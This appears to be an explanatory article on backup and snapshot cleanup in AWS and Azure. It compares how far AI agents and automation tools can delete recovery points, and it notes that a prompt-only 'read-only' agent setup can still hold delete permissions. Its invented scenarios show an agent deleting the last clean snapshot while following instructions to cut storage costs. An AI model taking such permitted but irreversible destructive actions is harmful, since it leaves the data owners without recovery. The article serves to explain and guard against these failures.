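# AI agents that delete backups as part of their job: storage cleanup, cost cutting and retention

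## What does storage cleanup and backup lifecycle work consist of?

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps so that it can recover if the original is lost or damaged, for example when a disk fails, a faulty software update overwrites customer records, an employee deletes the wrong folder, or intruders encrypt files and demand a ransom. Recovery depends on having a copy from before the damage. Because storage costs money, organisations also delete old backups, move them to cheaper storage or shorten the time they keep them.

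System administrators and their scripts have long done this work. Some organisations now give part of it to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other systems. A cleanup agent is an AI agent whose task includes deleting stored data, snapshots or backups, or changing how long the organisation keeps them. A cleanup agent that deletes a backup may be following its instructions.

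Much of this storage belongs to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, with its Azure service, are two of the largest. Their customers rely heavily on snapshots, which are saved copies of a disk or database at one moment. A snapshot often stores only what changed since the previous one. A recovery point is any saved state from which someone can restore data, whether a snapshot or a full backup. AWS uses "recovery point" and "backup" interchangeably in *Backup creation, maintenance, and restore* (2025).

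### How snapshots share storage

A virtual disk consists of many small blocks of data. The first snapshot of a disk copies every block that holds data. Each later snapshot is incremental, which means it copies only the blocks that changed since the previous snapshot and points to existing copies of the rest. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives an example for Elastic Block Store (EBS), Amazon's virtual-disk service. The disk starts with 10 GiB of data (a GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte), and the first snapshot stores all of it. Then 4 GiB change, so the second snapshot stores those 4 and points to the first for the other 6. Then 2 GiB of new data are added, and the third snapshot stores only those 2. Together the three snapshots take up 16 GiB, while three full copies would take up 32.

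According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot*, deleting a snapshot removes only the blocks that no other snapshot references, so the other snapshots stay intact. If a customer with the first two snapshots above deletes the older one, 4 GiB are deleted and the other 6 GiB stay, because the newer snapshot still uses them. The customer can still restore the whole disk from the newer snapshot, but can no longer return it to its state when the older one was taken.

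Azure gets a similar result by merging recovery points. According to Microsoft, when a recovery point expires, the service deletes the blocks that the next retained recovery point has overwritten and merges the rest into that recovery point. Microsoft warns that storage use may therefore shrink gradually, and not in proportion to the number of recovery points that expired.

An invented case, the example database, puts numbers on this. It holds 2,000 GB. Every day 40 GB of it changes, and no block changes twice during the period that the snapshots cover. The owner takes one snapshot a day and keeps each for 35 days. The oldest snapshot accounts for the full 2,000 GB and each of the other 34 adds 40 GB:

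2,000 + 34 × 40 = 3,360 GB

At an assumed price of $0.05 per GB-month (one gigabyte stored for one month), that comes to $168 a month. The charge depends on both the amount of data and how long it is stored (AWS, *How am I billed for my Amazon EBS snapshots?*). Thirty-five full copies would take 70,000 GB and cost $3,500 a month.

The figures other than the price are illustrative, and real databases rewrite some blocks constantly and others never. AWS's *Pricing and billing for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots* gives $0.05 per GB-month as the standard rate. Rates vary by region, and AWS charges ¥0.277 per GB-month in its China regions, so anyone working from an actual bill needs the current price list for their own region.

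Deleting a snapshot from the middle of the example's run frees no space, because other snapshots share every block in it. Blocks that have not yet changed are also in every earlier snapshot, and blocks that have already had their one change are also in every later one. Deleting the oldest snapshot frees 40 GB, the old versions of the blocks that changed the day after it was taken.

### The life of a recovery point

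A recovery point is created at a person's request or, far more often, on a schedule. On AWS, the schedule can be part of a lifecycle rule, a standing instruction for the storage service to move or delete data when it reaches a set age. AWS's *Amazon Data Lifecycle Manager*, which introduces the service that runs such rules for snapshots, lists among the service's benefits keeping the backups that auditors require and cutting storage costs by deleting outdated ones. One rule can therefore serve two conflicting purposes.

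AWS's *Create Amazon Data Lifecycle Manager custom policy for EBS snapshots* describes the parts of such a rule. The rule selects disks by tag, a label that the customer attaches, such as a cost centre number. It sets when to take snapshots and either how many to keep, from 1 to 1,000, or how long to keep them, from one day to 100 years. The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a recovery point before deletion is allowed. A rule that works by count sets that period only indirectly. For example, 35 snapshots cover about five weeks at one a day, but only about two and a half weeks if someone doubles the frequency without changing the count.

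Some recovery points move to cheaper storage partway through their lives. AWS's archive tier costs $0.0125 per GB-month, a quarter of the standard rate, with a 90-day minimum charge and a retrieval fee of $0.03 per GB. But AWS converts each snapshot to a full copy when archiving it, so it no longer shares blocks with neighbouring snapshots. Archiving one snapshot from the middle of the example database's run would free no space in the standard tier and would add a 2,000 GB copy at $25 a month. Archiving makes more sense for snapshots taken far apart, and Data Lifecycle Manager allows it only on schedules that create snapshots at most once every 28 days.

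A recovery point expires at the end of its retention period, which means the service may delete it. The purge is the final erasure, after which nobody can recover the data. It can happen at expiry or some time later. For example, AWS's Recycle Bin keeps deleted snapshots if the customer has set up a rule covering them, and Azure's soft delete feature keeps a machine's backups for 14 days after someone deletes them. The purge window is the period during which a person can still undo the deletion.

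### Why old copies pile up

Many recovery points don't follow this course and have to be cleaned up, most often because deleting a disk on AWS leaves its snapshots in place. A lifecycle rule that keeps a set number of snapshots stops managing them once the disk is deleted, so they stay until a person removes them. A rule that works by age continues to delete snapshots as they expire but always leaves the last one.

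Backups can be left behind in many other ways. If someone removes the tag from a disk, the rule stops managing that disk's snapshots. If an age-based rule goes into an error state, snapshots that were due to expire during that time stay indefinitely. Deleting a rule generally leaves behind the snapshots it made, according to AWS's *Delete Amazon Data Lifecycle Manager policies*. Commvault's *Automated AMI and EBS Snapshot Cleanup for Amazon EC2*, part of the manual for a commercial backup product, lists other causes, including permanently shutting down a protected server or removing it from a backup group. On Azure, if a customer deletes a virtual machine (a rented server) without first stopping its backups, Microsoft keeps the last recovery point, and bills for it, until someone takes action.

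Deleting unused disks can add to the number of snapshots whose disks no longer exist. For example, AWS offers an automated rule that finds disks that have had no server attached for 32 days or more, takes a snapshot of each and deletes the disk.

Most of these defaults are sensible. The last snapshot of a deleted disk may be the only surviving copy of its data, and a provider that erased such snapshots automatically would eventually destroy something a customer wanted. But keeping them means that leftovers nobody needs appear in the same list as last surviving copies, with no obvious way to tell them apart.

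Schedules also keep running after the projects they served have ended, because customers forget about them. AWS even recommends its lifecycle rules as "set-and-forget". Daly, in *The Case of Too Many EBS Volumes*, a story from the FinOps Foundation (a body for people who manage cloud spending), says forgotten disks are extremely common among engineers new to the cloud and accumulate slowly at small scale. Slow growth means there is no obvious day to clean them up. An engineer writing for LogicMonitor, a company that sells monitoring software, recalls being told to help trace the sources of cloud costs and deleting the email. A better billing tool later showed him a "mountain of orphaned EBS snapshots". His reaction was reasonable, because an engineer who cleans up snapshots saves the company money but takes the blame for deleting the wrong one. A manager could understandably want to give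 the job to software.

### Three ways to remove a backup

A person or an agent with this job can delete a single recovery point, edit a lifecycle rule or change a retention period. All three can lead to permanent data loss, but they differ in how much data they affect and how soon.

Deleting one recovery point, a backup from a single moment, is the narrowest action and the easiest to see. The person deleting it has to specify its identifier and, in AWS's web console, type "delete" to confirm.

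Editing a lifecycle rule changes what the service will do from then on for every disk the rule covers, even if the edit doesn't mention deletion. Data Lifecycle Manager backs up only disks that carry the right tag, so tidying up a disk's tags can stop its backups without removing any existing snapshots. The missing backups may go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

A retention period can be a single number, and the effect of changing it depends on the service. Suppose the owner of the example database cuts the period from 35 days to 7. With AWS Backup, Amazon's central backup service, the new period applies only to future backups, according to AWS's *Update a backup plan*. The 35 existing backups expire on their original schedule, so the owner has weeks to notice a mistake. On Azure, the change also applies to existing recovery points. According to a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's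 question forum (2021), the service marks the affected points for pruning at its next clean-up job. In this example, it would mark 28 of the 35.

Changes to the retention period don't work the same way across AWS either. Continuous backups of databases in RDS and Aurora, Amazon's managed database services, let a customer restore to any moment within that period. These backups have only one recovery point at a time, and AWS's *Changing your retention period* states that AWS Backup applies the new period to that existing recovery point.

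Customers can set the retention period for RDS's own automated backups anywhere from 0 to 35 days, and zero turns the backups off, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*. Setting it to zero also deletes every automated backup the database already has, according to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* (2025). Deleting one retained backup in the console requires typing "delete me", but the steps that AWS lists for setting the period to zero include no typed confirmation, only the ordinary buttons for changing a database's settings. In AWS Backup, a value of -1 means that recovery points are kept indefinitely. A person or agent who carries a habit from one service to another can make a serious mistake by entering one wrong value.

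### Two people with a stake

Each of these actions matters to the person responsible for the bill and to the recovery owner, who is responsible for whether the data can be restored. One person may hold both roles in a small firm, but in a large one the two may never have met.

The cost of the example database's snapshots is easier to see than their value. They add $168 to the bill every month, but they are useful only if somebody needs one, and most will expire unused. Cost-cutting tools understandably work from the bill. AWS's FinOps Agent, a preview product that suggests savings, ranks its suggestions by estimated monthly savings unless the user changes the order. According to AWS's *Surfacing cost optimization recommendations*, each suggestion includes the affected resource, the recommended change, the expected saving and the effort involved. That list does not include whether anyone might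 need the data back.

According to AWS's *delete_snapshot* documentation, the command takes the snapshot's identifier and an optional "dry run" setting, which checks only whether the caller has permission. AWS refuses some requests, such as those to delete a snapshot that a registered machine image (a template for starting servers) depends on or one that AWS Backup manages. Those checks concern links between objects in the customer's account, so a snapshot can pass all of them and still be the only good copy of something.

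Suppose a faulty update starts corrupting records in the example database on day 20, and nobody notices until day 30. The snapshot from day 19 is then the newest clean copy. On day 25, an agent told to reduce storage deletes it, along with a snapshot left over from a test server the company retired two years earlier. The two delete commands differ only in the snapshot identifier, the agent has permission for both, and both succeed.

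## What are AI agents now allowed to do in this work?

The agent in that example had permission to delete both snapshots. Whether a real agent has that permission depends on its maker and its customer. AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM), which holds a list of permitted actions for each person or program and checks every request against it. Creating and deleting snapshots require separate permissions. An agent without permission to delete snapshots can't delete one, even if its language model generates a request to do so.

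Vendors use "agent" both for language-model agents, which work out their own steps, and for rule-based automation, which applies an action that a person chose in advance to everything that meets set conditions. "Autonomous" is used just as loosely. The FinOps X conference listing *From Reactive to FinOps Autonomous Optimization* describes an "autonomous" workflow at the financial data company S&P Global in which AI agents decide how to resize servers but people still approve the changes.

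### AWS's four tiers

AWS describes four tiers of automation in a 2026 post, *How AWS thinks about FinOps Automation and Trust*. FinOps means managing cloud spending.

1. Read-only insight: the software analyses costs and reports on them, for example by tracing the cause of a sudden rise in spending.
2. Changes that a person approves: the software proposes a change and waits for someone to accept it.
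3. Preset rules: the customer writes a rule once and the software applies it on a schedule.
4. Autonomy within boundaries: the customer hands over whole tasks, such as monitoring costs and writing tickets, and limits which systems the software can reach.

AWS uses its FinOps Agent as an example both of agents that only read data and report on it and of agents that act on their own within set limits. Compute Optimizer, a service that recommends cheaper configurations, can delete idle disks with a person's approval or under a preset rule. AWS lists Budget Actions, which respond when spending passes a limit, among the changes that a person approves.

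The tiers rank tools by how little a person has to do, which is a poor guide to how much a tool can destroy. The FinOps Agent ranks highest but can't delete a customer's disks or snapshots, while Compute Optimizer ranks lower and can delete disks every day without anyone looking at them.

### The FinOps Agent reports and writes tickets

On 9 June 2026, AWS (2026) announced the public preview of the FinOps Agent, a language-model agent that answers questions about costs, presents possible savings, investigates unusual spending and repeats tasks on a schedule. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, it can take only three actions that affect other systems: creating an issue in Jira (work-tracking software), commenting on a Jira issue and posting a message in Slack (workplace chat).

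A person must approve the agent's Jira actions when they come from a chat or a one-off task. Scheduled tasks don't need this approval, because the customer authorises the agent in advance when setting them up. Slack messages never need approval. AWS warns that the model's output is probabilistic and makes the customer responsible for any action based on it.

*FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy* (2026), as edited on 2 October, gives AWS's FinOps agent almost entirely read-only permissions. The exceptions let the agent start some analyses of possible purchases and manage the event rules that its own service created. The agent may list a customer's disks but not their snapshots, and it may not delete either.

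The October policy also lets the agent read Compute Optimizer's automation rules and the history of what they did. AWS's setup guide from June did not include those permissions. Read access does not let the agent start a deletion, because starting an automated action requires a separate permission that the policy leaves out. According to the June guide, AWS's activity log can record which user the agent was acting for.

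Any deletion happens outside AWS's FinOps Agent. The agent takes its list of idle resources from other AWS services and can summarise an item in a Jira ticket for the engineering team. In one sample request from AWS's guide to these recommendations, the agent reviews new savings every Monday and creates the tickets. A team that adopts this request gets a weekly queue of suggested deletions without having approved any of the tickets. If the team passes the queue to a coding agent that has permission to delete, the FinOps Agent's limits don't stop the coding agent from deleting the resources.

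The post on the four tiers suggests otherwise. As an example of easy reversal, it describes the agent deleting an idle disk and restoring it from a snapshot. Neither the guardrail page nor the permissions show that the FinOps Agent can do this. The description fits Compute Optimizer, so the post is probably using "agent" for AWS's automation in general. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches FinOps agent to bring AI cost governance to cloud spend* (2026), however, AWS deliberately kept a person in the loop, and Jerry Rapisarda, the AWS director responsible for cost management, spoke of "a trust arc that needs to be earned" before agents act fully on their own.

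These limits apply to a preview product and may not last. IAMTrail, an independent site that tracks AWS's permission policies, records a new policy for the FinOps Agent dated 20 November 2026 (*AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy*, 2026). The policy lists 239 actions across 41 services. That count doesn't show whether any of them delete storage, so a customer should search the policy for delete permissions before relying on the October description.

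AWS has also added cost work to a broader product, its Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that AWS made the agent generally available at its 2026 conference, with the financial features still in preview. The Ops Agent can help resolve operational problems as well as investigate them. Resolving a problem may require wider permissions than writing a ticket, so the FinOps Agent's limits may not apply to the Ops Agent.

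### Compute Optimizer deletes disks and adds snapshots

AWS counts Compute Optimizer's automation among its "AI-powered features", but the automation follows fixed criteria, such as requiring that a disk has not been attached to a server for 32 days. A person can pick disks from a list and confirm the deletion, or write a rule that runs daily, weekly or monthly. AWS introduced these rules on 21 November 2025 (AWS, 2025).

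One rule can cover many accounts and every region. According to AWS's introduction to the feature, the customer can preview the matching disks before switching the rule on. The preview shows only those that match that day. A disk that qualifies three months later is deleted without anyone seeing it listed, unless someone happens to check the automation's records.

To undo a deletion, a person opens the record of the event and starts a rollback, which creates a new disk from the snapshot that Compute Optimizer took before the deletion. The new disk has a different identifier, so any script or setting that used the old identifier must be updated. Starting an automated action and rolling one back require separate permissions, so a customer can let someone reverse deletions but not start them.

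AWS's *ComputeOptimizerAutomationServiceRolePolicy* (2025) allows Compute Optimizer to create snapshots, modify and delete disks, and create the new disks that a rollback needs. The policy does not allow it to delete snapshots or change retention periods, so someone else has to remove the snapshots it creates.

The policy also lets customers exempt a disk by tagging it "exclude-from-compute-optimizer-automation", because it only permits the automation to modify or delete disks without that tag. This is a stronger protection than an instruction to skip the disk, because AWS refuses the request even if the automation makes it by mistake. Removing the tag ends the protection, and people who tidy up tags may not know what this one is for.

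Since 24 February 2026, Compute Optimizer has also labelled the snapshots it takes, linking each one to the event that created it (AWS, 2026). The label makes them easier to tell apart from ordinary leftover snapshots, but it does not stop another tool from deleting them.

AWS's *Enabling Automation*, from the documentation for its China regions, says that a customer who turns the feature on authorises Compute Optimizer to create snapshots and to delete and modify disks. That consent also extends to future functions, and the same page says Amazon may later expand the kinds of recommendation the service can carry out and the resources it can manage. An organisation that agreed because the feature never deletes snapshots would need to check from time to time that this is still true.

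### Budget Actions restrict and stop things

AWS Budget Actions are rules that take effect when actual or forecast spending crosses a threshold. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, customers can have them run automatically or wait for a person's approval. An action can apply a policy that restricts what people or whole accounts may do, or it can target particular servers and databases. CURC's *AWS*, a guide for users of a research computing service, gives stopping a server as an example. The available actions do not include deleting storage.

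A badly written budget action could still leave an organisation short of backups. AWS suggests using a restrictive policy to stop people from creating more servers once costs run high. Snapshots are also created through EC2, AWS's server service, so a policy that blocks all creation there could stop new snapshots too. Existing recovery points would keep expiring without being replaced.

### Datadog deletes snapshots

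Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems and their costs. Its *Cost Optimization Automations* describes rule-based automation in which the customer chooses one type of recommendation, a scope and a schedule, and the software carries out the recommended action on everything that matches. The supported types include deleting unused EBS snapshots, so this is one of the few ready-made tools explicitly meant to remove recovery points.

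Datadog lists built-in safeguards for most types of deletion. The automation takes a snapshot of each unattached disk before deleting it, unless the customer turns this off. When it deletes unused snapshots, it skips any that a machine image refers to, and the customer can't turn that off.

The safeguard for snapshots is mandatory, but it protects much less than the default one for disks. AWS already refuses to delete a snapshot that a registered machine image depends on, so the safeguard mostly saves Datadog a failed request. It does nothing for a snapshot that no image uses, even if that snapshot is the last copy of a deleted disk. An automation that deletes a disk leaves a snapshot behind by default, but one that deletes a snapshot keeps no copy, because copying it first would save no money. The customer can still recover a deleted snapshot if they have set up AWS's Recycle Bin to cover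 it, but Datadog's list of safeguards includes no undo of its own.

Datadog can delete surplus backups that someone made by hand or with a script in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. It always keeps the two most recent such backups of each table, but both may have been made after the data was damaged.

Other entries in Datadog's list affect retention or delete the original data:

- It can set how long AWS keeps a customer's logs (records of what systems did). Datadog calls this reversible, because the customer can change the period again. Lengthening it later does not bring back logs that have already expired.
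- It can delete unused databases in RDS, tables in DynamoDB and clusters in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service. It always takes a final snapshot or backup first.
- On Azure and Google Cloud, it can delete unattached disks after taking a snapshot, which is again optional and on by default.
- It can delete an unused Azure SQL database. Datadog lists no safeguard for this and calls the deletion irreversible.

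The list has no type for deleting snapshots on Azure or Google Cloud.

Customers can also restrict an automation by account, region or tag, and cap the number of resources it acts on in each run. The cap slows a mistake but doesn't limit the total number of deletions, so a weekly automation that deletes 20 snapshots per run can still remove 1,040 a year. A capped automation starts with the resources that offer the highest potential savings, so it tends to delete the largest snapshots first.

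Human approval is another optional setting. If a customer turns it on, Datadog posts a summary of the targeted resources in Slack or Microsoft Teams and waits for someone to approve. One approval covers the whole run. Creating an automation requires permission to manage cloud costs in Datadog and permission to edit workflows, neither of which concerns backups. Someone responsible for cloud costs can therefore set up snapshot deletion without involving the person responsible for recovery. A user can dismiss the recommendation to delete a particular snapshot, but the automation skips that snapshot only until the dismissal expires.

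### A read-only agent and a script writer

Some language-model agents have instructions and permissions that limit them to reading data. agenticdevops' *AWS FinOps Agent* (2026), a very small open-source project unconnected with AWS's product of the same name, scans a customer's accounts each week and reports waste, including disks that no server uses. Its IAM policy allows the agent to perform 29 read-only actions and upload reports. Its prompt contains safety rules, and the software that runs the agent blocks commands that begin with "delete", "terminate", "stop" or "modify".

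AWS enforces only the IAM policy, and only if someone attaches it to the credentials the agent uses. The prompt works only if the model follows it, and the command filter works only if someone has set up the software correctly. The project's installation steps do not include attaching the policy, and the agent goes through every set of AWS credentials stored on the user's computer. An engineer who follows the quick start with an administrator's credentials would have a "read-only" agent with permission to delete everything, and only the prompt and the filter to prevent it from doing so.

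Other agents also write the commands for a person to run. nOps, which sells cost-management software, offers a language-model agent called Clara. The company's announcement includes a sample request to review EBS snapshots older than 60 days, mark them for archiving or deletion and show the top 25 with their costs, and another for a Python script that deletes those snapshots.

The announcement does not specify who should review the script or whose credentials it should use. In 2024, nOps gave its platform a read-only role by default. If Clara works under the same arrangement, the agent can't delete anything itself and the script runs with the permissions of whichever engineer starts it. A person then has to start the deletion, but may have only a few lines of code and a list of identifiers to judge it by. An approval in Datadog comes with a record of the run and a cap on its size, whereas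 a script has only the checks that the model wrote into it.

### Backup vendors and tool servers

Rubrik, which sells backup and security software, has a product called Agent Cloud for controlling other AI agents. According to its product brief, customers can set policies on destructive actions, and the software detects and blocks violations as they happen. Rubrik therefore supplies guardrails for cleanup agents, but this doesn't show whether its own assistant can delete recovery points or change how long customers keep them.

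Outside software can also operate Rubrik. Blink, which makes security automation software, supplies ready-made actions that take a Rubrik snapshot, place data under legal hold (an order to preserve it for a legal case) or list what is under hold. None of them deletes a snapshot or shortens retention. Blink also offers a custom action that customers define themselves, so any limit on what a workflow could do would have to come from the permissions of the Rubrik account it uses.

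Language-model agents most often get direct power to delete through a tool server, a program that offers a set of operations to any connected agent. Many of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Glama, a directory of these servers, lists one for VMware, a widely used system for running virtual machines, with a tool that permanently deletes a machine's snapshot. The tool's description includes instructions to list the snapshots first to get their exact names and to get the user's confirmation, along with a warning that deletion is irreversible. Glama rates this guidance five out of five for how well it helps an agent choose the right tool. The software that runs the agent determines whether a person actually gets to confirm.

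Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* includes a tool called "delete_snapshot" for Pub/Sub, its service for passing messages between programs. A Pub/Sub snapshot records which messages a subscriber has already dealt with, so that the subscriber can go back and process the others. It is not a copy of a disk. Deleting a snapshot immediately drops the messages it was retaining. An agent told to clear out old snapshots could easily mistake this for the right tool because of its name.

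When a customer connects an agent to a tool server, the customer, rather than the vendor, decides what the agent is allowed to do. AWS can restrict its FinOps Agent by leaving permissions out of a policy that AWS wrote. A general-purpose agent connected to a deletion tool can delete whatever its credentials allow, and those credentials often belong to an engineer who needs them for other work.

### The tools compared

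| Tool | Kind of software | What it may delete | Who approves | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS FinOps Agent, as of October 2026 | Language model | No disks or snapshots; it writes tickets and messages | The user, for Jira actions from a chat or one-off task; nobody for scheduled tasks or Slack | No deletion to undo |
| AWS Compute Optimizer automation | Rules | Disks unattached for 32 days or more; no snapshots | A person for each action, or the author of a rule once | Create a new disk from the automatic snapshot |
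| AWS Budget Actions | Rules | No storage; can restrict permissions and stop servers or databases | A person, or nobody if the customer chooses automatic running | Remove the restriction or restart the machine |
| Datadog, unused EBS snapshots | Rules | Snapshots that no machine image uses | A person in Slack or Teams, if the customer turns approval on | Only through a Recycle Bin rule that the customer already has |
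| Datadog, surplus DynamoDB backups | Rules | All but the two most recent on-demand backups | Same optional approval | Datadog lists no undo |
| Datadog, unattached disks | Rules | Disks | Same optional approval | Restore from the snapshot, unless the customer turned it off |
| Datadog, log retention | Rules | Logs, by setting how long AWS keeps them | Same optional approval | Change the period back; expired logs stay lost |
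| agenticdevops agent | Language model | Nothing, if the user attaches the supplied policy | No deletion to approve | No deletion to undo |
| nOps Clara | Language model | Writes a script that deletes snapshots | Whoever runs the script | Only through a Recycle Bin rule that the customer already has |
| Rubrik through Blink | Rules | Nothing with the ready-made actions; custom actions vary | Depends on the workflow | Depends on the custom action |
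| VMware tool server listed by Glama | Tool for a language model | Virtual-machine snapshots | The user, if the agent follows the tool's description | No undo |
| Google Cloud Pub/Sub tool | Tool for a language model | Pub/Sub snapshots and the messages they retain | Depends on the software that runs the agent | No undo |

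## How can a permitted deletion remove a copy that was needed?

An agent can have permission for a deletion, follow its instructions exactly and still destroy a copy that the company needed. This usually happens because the agent has information about a recovery point's age and approximate cost, but not its purpose. Scripts and rule-based tools also lack information about purpose, and they produce many of the lists that language-model agents work from.

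### Backups always look unused

Cost tools find waste by looking for things nobody uses, which works for much of what a company rents. Datadog's *Cloud Cost Recommendations* recommends deleting disks with no reads or writes and RDS databases with no client connections. Inactivity is a reasonable sign of waste in both cases, because working disks and databases get regular use.

Nobody reads a snapshot until something goes wrong, so a vital snapshot and a worthless one look equally unused. Tools therefore use age instead. Datadog recommends deleting EBS snapshots that are at least 90 days old. CloudZero's *Excessive RDS Backup Retention*, from another seller of cost software, flags RDS backups and manual snapshots older than 90 days as "potentially exceeding business or compliance requirements". The "potentially" is needed because age alone can't show what a customer's requirements are.

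Other limits are much shorter. *Governance Recommendations*, from Harness, a company that sells software for building and running cloud systems, lists ready-made rules that delete Google Cloud snapshots older than 14 days and RDS snapshots older than 28 days. Suppose a firm takes one Google Cloud snapshot on the first of each month and keeps twelve so it can look back a year. If someone runs the 14-day rule on the 20th, the firm loses all twelve, because even the newest is 19 days old.

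An old snapshot is more likely than a new one to be a leftover. But a company that keeps old copies on purpose usually keeps only a few, and a rule that deletes snapshots by age removes all of them.

A resource that is rarely used may still be needed to read a backup. Harness also has a rule that deletes Azure key vaults, which store encryption keys and passwords, if they received fewer than 10 requests in the past 72 hours. A company that encrypts an archive with its own key may need that key only during a restore. Deleting the vault would leave every backup in place but make the archive unreadable, unless someone noticed in time to recover the vault.

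### Two cleanups that combine

Compute Optimizer can take a snapshot of a disk that has had no server attached for 32 days and then delete the disk. Harness has a rule that deletes snapshots whose disk no longer exists. That is the published rule's only condition, so it has no minimum age and no exception for snapshots that another tool took as a precaution.

Deleting an idle disk is safe when a snapshot of it remains, and deleting a snapshot whose disk is gone makes sense because such snapshots are often leftovers. A company that does both can delete a disk and then its only backup.

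In the invented timeline below, a company moves its accounts to a new system. The old server's disk holds invoices that nobody copied across, and the company has not set up AWS's Recycle Bin.

| Date | What happens | Remaining copy of the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An engineer shuts down the old server and detaches its disk | The disk |
| 3 April | The disk has been unattached for 32 days and now qualifies for deletion | The disk |
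| 6 April | Compute Optimizer's weekly rule takes a snapshot and deletes the disk | The snapshot |
| 4 May | The company's monthly run of the Harness rule deletes the snapshot, because its disk no longer exists | None |
| 19 October | An auditor asks for an invoice, and an engineer tries to restore the disk | None |

The engineer may struggle to find out what happened, because Compute Optimizer's dashboard shows only the past six months by default, according to AWS's *Automation events*. By 19 October, the deletion is no longer on the opening screen. The engineer can widen the filter to the past year, find the event and start a rollback, but the rollback will fail because it needs the snapshot that Compute Optimizer took, which no longer exists.

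A minimum age would have postponed the loss. With Datadog's 90-day threshold, the snapshot would have survived until at least 5 July. Commvault's software checks for orphaned snapshots every six hours but by default deletes them only once they are 15 days old. Either delay helps only if someone notices that the data is missing before the delay ends, and nobody looked for the invoices until October.

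AWS says a deleted disk's data "remains fully recoverable" because of the snapshot, which is true only while the snapshot exists. Datadog gives each recommendation a risk score, and medium risk includes data that can be restored from a snapshot. A disk deletion that fits this definition in April is irreversible by May if another tool has deleted the snapshot.

Rick Wise sells a cost-cutting agent called CloudWise, which takes a snapshot of a disk and tests the deletion in a dry run before deleting the disk. An agent that is deleting a snapshot has no equivalent safeguard. In *How I Built an "Agentic" AWS Cost Optimizer (That Doesn't Break Production)*, Wise says the agent must not touch anything if the action can't be undone. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the agent from deleting any snapshot not covered by a purge window.

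People who clean up by hand know about this problem. *Why a deleted backup Lambda kept billing 9,400 EBS snapshots* describes a cleanup by Javed's consultancy, Infraforge, which found 9,408 snapshots costing $1,830 a month, left by a backup script that the client had retired thirteen months earlier. Javed warns that a snapshot that looks orphaned may still be needed. If a migration deletes a disk on Tuesday, a snapshot taken two hours earlier looks like a leftover on Wednesday, but it may be the only remaining copy.

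Before deleting the snapshots, Javed's team therefore picked twenty at random, confirmed that their disks no longer existed, and compared the snapshots' dates with the disks' deletion dates. A sample of twenty is weak evidence by itself, because if 1% of the 9,408 snapshots had been needed, a random sample of that size would have missed all of them about 82% of the time. The team also grouped every snapshot by its original disk, found only two disks, both deleted, and checked the list of recovery points in AWS Backup.

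The published figures are still inconsistent, because two disks with daily snapshots for 400 days would produce only 800 snapshots. Javed mentions retries, but reaching 9,408 would take nearly twelve per disk per day. The post also advertises the consultancy's services, which is another reason for some caution about its numbers. If they are correct, the team deleted more than 8,000 snapshots whose origin it had not properly explained.

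### Remote copies look like duplicates

Companies often keep a second copy of their backups in another region or account, so that a fire, outage or intruder in one place can't destroy both. On the bill, this looks like paying twice for the same data. If the owner of the example database copies all its snapshots to another region at the same price, the monthly cost rises from $168 to $336. An agent told to remove duplicates can halve the bill by deleting the remote copies.

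Restores from the original region still work after the deletion, so the company discovers the loss only when that region or account becomes unavailable.

A search for snapshots whose disks no longer exist can also flag remote copies by mistake. A disk exists in one region, so a snapshot copied to another region is stored apart from its disk. A script that looks for the disk only in the snapshot's region would treat every remote copy as an orphan.

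*Automated Cross-Region Cleanup of Orphaned EBS Snapshots*, an article on Amazon's question-and-answer site AWS re:Post, lists copies in several regions as one cause of orphaned snapshots and rising costs. Its script, which the article suggests running every seven days, checks every region. It deletes any snapshot that is more than seven days old and has one of the chosen tags, unless a machine image uses that snapshot.

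The script never checks whether a snapshot is orphaned. Suppose a company's backup tool keeps snapshots for 30 days, and the company enters that tool's tag in the script but leaves the age limit at one week. The script would then delete good backups once they passed that age, along with their copies in other regions.

The script starts in a test mode that only prints what it would delete. The list gives each snapshot's identifier, region, time and tags, but not whether the backup tool still relies on the snapshot. A person reviewing the list would see the expected tags and could easily approve it. An agent that adapts the script would have the same problem unless it added a check for whether the backup tool still relies on each snapshot.

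### The inventory leaves out why a copy exists

Trend Micro, a security software company, includes a sample inventory in its instructions for deleting old EBS snapshots. Each record lists the snapshot's ID, original disk, disk size, start time, status, whether it is encrypted, the account number and a free-text description. One record has the description "Initial EBS root snapshot (January 2015)". That record does not include the name of anyone who wanted the snapshot or a reason for keeping it. Customers can add these details in optional tags.

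Legal holds are easy to miss because a hold may begin with a letter to the legal department, and nothing changes in the storage account until someone turns that letter into a setting. Similarly, AWS's exclusion tag for Compute Optimizer works only if someone who knows that the disk matters has already attached it.

A cleanup rule can select a copy for deletion because of the setting its owner used to keep it. Harness has a rule for Redshift data warehouses that deletes snapshots older than 35 days if their retention period is "lifetime", which means that AWS keeps them until someone deletes them. Some owners choose this setting to keep a snapshot, but it is also the default for manual snapshots, so it doesn't show whether the owner chose it or just left the default in place.

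After the cleanup, Javed's team started tagging every new snapshot with its owner, the process that made it and the date after which it is safe to delete. A weekly job deletes snapshots whose date has passed and flags any that are more than 90 days old and have no date. This is an improvement, but the date reflects what the owner expected when the snapshot was made. If a lawsuit begins a year later, someone must change the dates before the weekly job deletes the snapshots.

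### Shortening retention can delete existing copies

Deleting snapshots one by one produces a list of what will be deleted. Shortening a retention period changes only one number, but it can remove many recovery points if the service applies the new period to existing copies. The table shows the effects of shortening it.

| Service | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|
| AWS Backup plans, ordinary backups | None; existing backups keep their original expiry dates |
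| AWS Backup, continuous backups of RDS and Aurora | The new period applies to the existing recovery point after the next backup finishes |
| RDS automated backups | The new period applies as soon as possible; zero deletes every automated backup |
| S3, Amazon's object storage, with a new expiry rule | Objects already past the new age join a queue for removal |
| Azure Backup for virtual machines | The new period applies to existing recovery points |

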